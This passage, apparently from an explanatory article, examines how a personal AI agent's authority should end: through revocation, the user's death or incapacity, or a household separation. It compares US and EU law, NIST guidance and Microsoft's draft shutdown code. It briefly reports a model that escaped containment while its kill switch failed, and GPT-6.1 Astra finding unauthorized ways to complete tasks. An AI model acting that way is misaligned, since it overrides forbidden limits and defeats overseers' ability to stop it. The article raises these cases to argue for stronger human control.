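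Lena will probably want her agent back when she gets a new phone, but most personal agents have few rules for ending their authority permanently. The law has much more experience with powers of attorney, documents that authorize one person to handle another's legal or financial affairs.

Most American states have adopted the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute from 2006. The table compares its main rules with what would probably happen to an ordinary personal agent.

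| Event | Power of attorney under the Act | Personal agent |
|---|---|---|
| The user revokes it | The authority ends | Each credential works until it expires or a service cancels it |
| The purpose is complete | The authority ends | Continues unless the grant had an end date |
| The user becomes unable to make decisions | Continues unless the document provides otherwise | Continues because nothing tells it to stop |
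| The user dies | The authority ends | Continues until someone closes the accounts or a payment fails |
| The user and the person holding the power file for divorce | That person's authority ends unless the document provides otherwise | A former partner's access continues until someone removes it |

The Act has its own version of the 30-minute gap. If the person with the power, or someone dealing with them, doesn't know that it has ended and acts in good faith, the action still binds the person who granted it or their heirs. The Act leaves some of the risk with the granter because a bank can't check every day whether each customer has revoked the power. A software service could check each time, so it is harder to justify leaving this risk with Lena.

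Someone acting under a power of attorney must keep a record of receipts, payments and transactions. They must also follow the known wishes of the person they represent, and act in that person's best interest when those wishes are unknown. A human will usually notice that Lena is in hospital, but a personal AI agent may notice only that she has stopped replying, which could also mean that she is on holiday.

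The rule on incapacity is still a useful model. If Lena were unconscious after an accident, she would probably want the agent to keep paying her rent and electricity bill, but not to book next summer's holiday. She could mark in advance the payments that should continue and choose someone who may stop them. The agent could pause everything else if she doesn't respond for, say, two weeks. This would sometimes interrupt a harmless task, but she could resume it with one approval.

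### When the user dies

Lena's agent may keep running after she dies. A cloud-run agent needs only a paid subscription and working credentials, and her death doesn't automatically cancel its token at the airline. If she left it a standing instruction to buy a cheap flight, it could charge her card before her family knows the agent exists.

In nearly every American state, the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act of 2015 determines who gets access to a dead person's online records. A choice the user made in the company's own tool for this purpose comes first, then the user's will, then the company's terms of service. The executor can generally get the contents of private messages only if the user consented, but can more easily get a list of them. It is unclear whether conversations with an agent count as private messages, since the other party is a program.

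An executor can also ask a company to close the account. The company has 60 days to comply after receiving the required documents, which is enough time for an agent to renew a monthly subscription twice. The Act treats an account mainly as a store of records and has no special rule for a program that keeps making purchases. The executor therefore has to rely on the bank to block the card and on ordinary law to dispute the purchases.

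Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 2018 that a dead teenager's parents could inherit her contract with Facebook, including access to her messages. By the same reasoning, heirs could probably take over a subscription to an agent. German law also presumes that a person's instructions to a human representative remain valid after death, until the heirs revoke them. This keeps urgent business going, but if an agent follows the same rule, the heirs need a way to stop it.

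Google's Inactive Account Manager lets users have it notify chosen contacts or delete their account after 3 to 18 months without activity. A personal agent that signs in every night could prevent this, because its sign-ins may look like activity by the user. Companies should count only the person's actions when they decide whether an account is inactive.

#### Leaving a shared household

Digital-estate law doesn't apply when someone leaves a household for a reason other than death. If Lena and her partner separate, her partner's agent may still be able to read the family calendar, use a shared shopping account and operate the front door's electronic lock. Each account's owner has to remove the agent from that account, but may not know it has access.

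This can be dangerous if the former partner is abusive. The Safe Connections Act of 2022 requires American phone companies to separate a survivor's line from an abuser's shared plan within two business days of a valid request, but it covers only phone lines. A comparable rule for agents would let a survivor quickly find and remove another person's connections, without the company first asking that person for permission.

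### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act distinguishes between a general-purpose AI model, such as GPT-6 Astra, and an AI system built with one, such as a dot. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These additional duties almost certainly apply to the models behind the largest personal agents.

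The system itself must let people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. If Matt Robb had sold his keyboard in the EU, the rule would have required Meta to design Muse so that the buyer knew he was writing to an AI. Open-source agents such as nanoMuse are exempt from much of the Act but not from this duty.

The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and let a human interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. Organizations that use these systems must normally keep the logs for at least six months. Booking a holiday isn't a high-risk use, so the Act doesn't require these protections for Lena's trip. An employer that used a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use, could take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider.

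Lena has no duties as a user because the Act excludes personal, non-professional activity. The Act also gives her no specific right to a log or a stop button. That is a large omission, even if each purchase is small, because the agent can spend her money while she sleeps.

*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The Act reduces this problem by allowing the European Commission to evaluate powerful models and restrict their sale in the EU. The Commission still depends heavily on companies to test thoroughly and report the results honestly. OpenAI's researchers found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before anyone outside the company could have used it, and a regulator would struggle to match that speed.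 Public oversight would matter most if a company found similar faults and released the model anyway.

### NIST and agents on several machines

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical guidance that is voluntary for most private companies. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on the identity and authorization of software and AI agents. The centre proposed a project to demonstrate how organizations could use existing standards, including OAuth, to identify agents, limit their access and record their actions. It also asked for comments on how to link an agent's actions to the human who authorized them.

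NIST's concept paper is an early step in its work and sets no requirements. It also focused on organizations, so it is of little use for a private agent like Lena's.

Neither the AI Act nor the concept paper has a rule for one agent running on several machines. Such a rule could require every copy to check in with a shared record before acting, and to stop if it hasn't done so within a set time. With a 24-hour limit, Lena's laptop would lose its authority on Tuesday morning, after a day offline. On Thursday it would have to fetch her latest instructions before sending the hotel booking. The rule would make agents less useful in places with poor connections, but they could still read and draft offline, since neither commits Lena to anything.

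### Microsoft's draft code on shutdown

Some companies are drafting rules that require their models to accept being stopped. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around its rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

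These priorities fairly directly address the faults OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra. An agent that followed these priorities would stop when a hotel's website refused a booking, instead of looking for an unauthorized way to complete it. Lena might be annoyed to have no room, but she could deal with that more easily than with a purchase she had forbidden.

The main objection is that a code describes how a model should behave but can't guarantee that it will. TechSpot reported in September that OpenAI had paused training after a model escaped containment and its kill switch failed. A personal agent therefore needs a stop mechanism that works without the model's cooperation, such as ending the program and cancelling its credentials.

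An agent that accepts shutdown also needs rules about who can stop and restart it. The stranger with Lena's phone does little harm by pressing "Stop", but should not be able to press "Resume". A sensible design would let any signed-in device pause the agent but require a fingerprint or security key to restart it.

An immediate stop can also leave a job half done. If Lena stops her agent after it has paid for her outbound flight to Lisbon but before it has booked the return, she has only a one-way ticket. The program should show her which steps the airline has confirmed and which are still open, so she can finish the booking herself.
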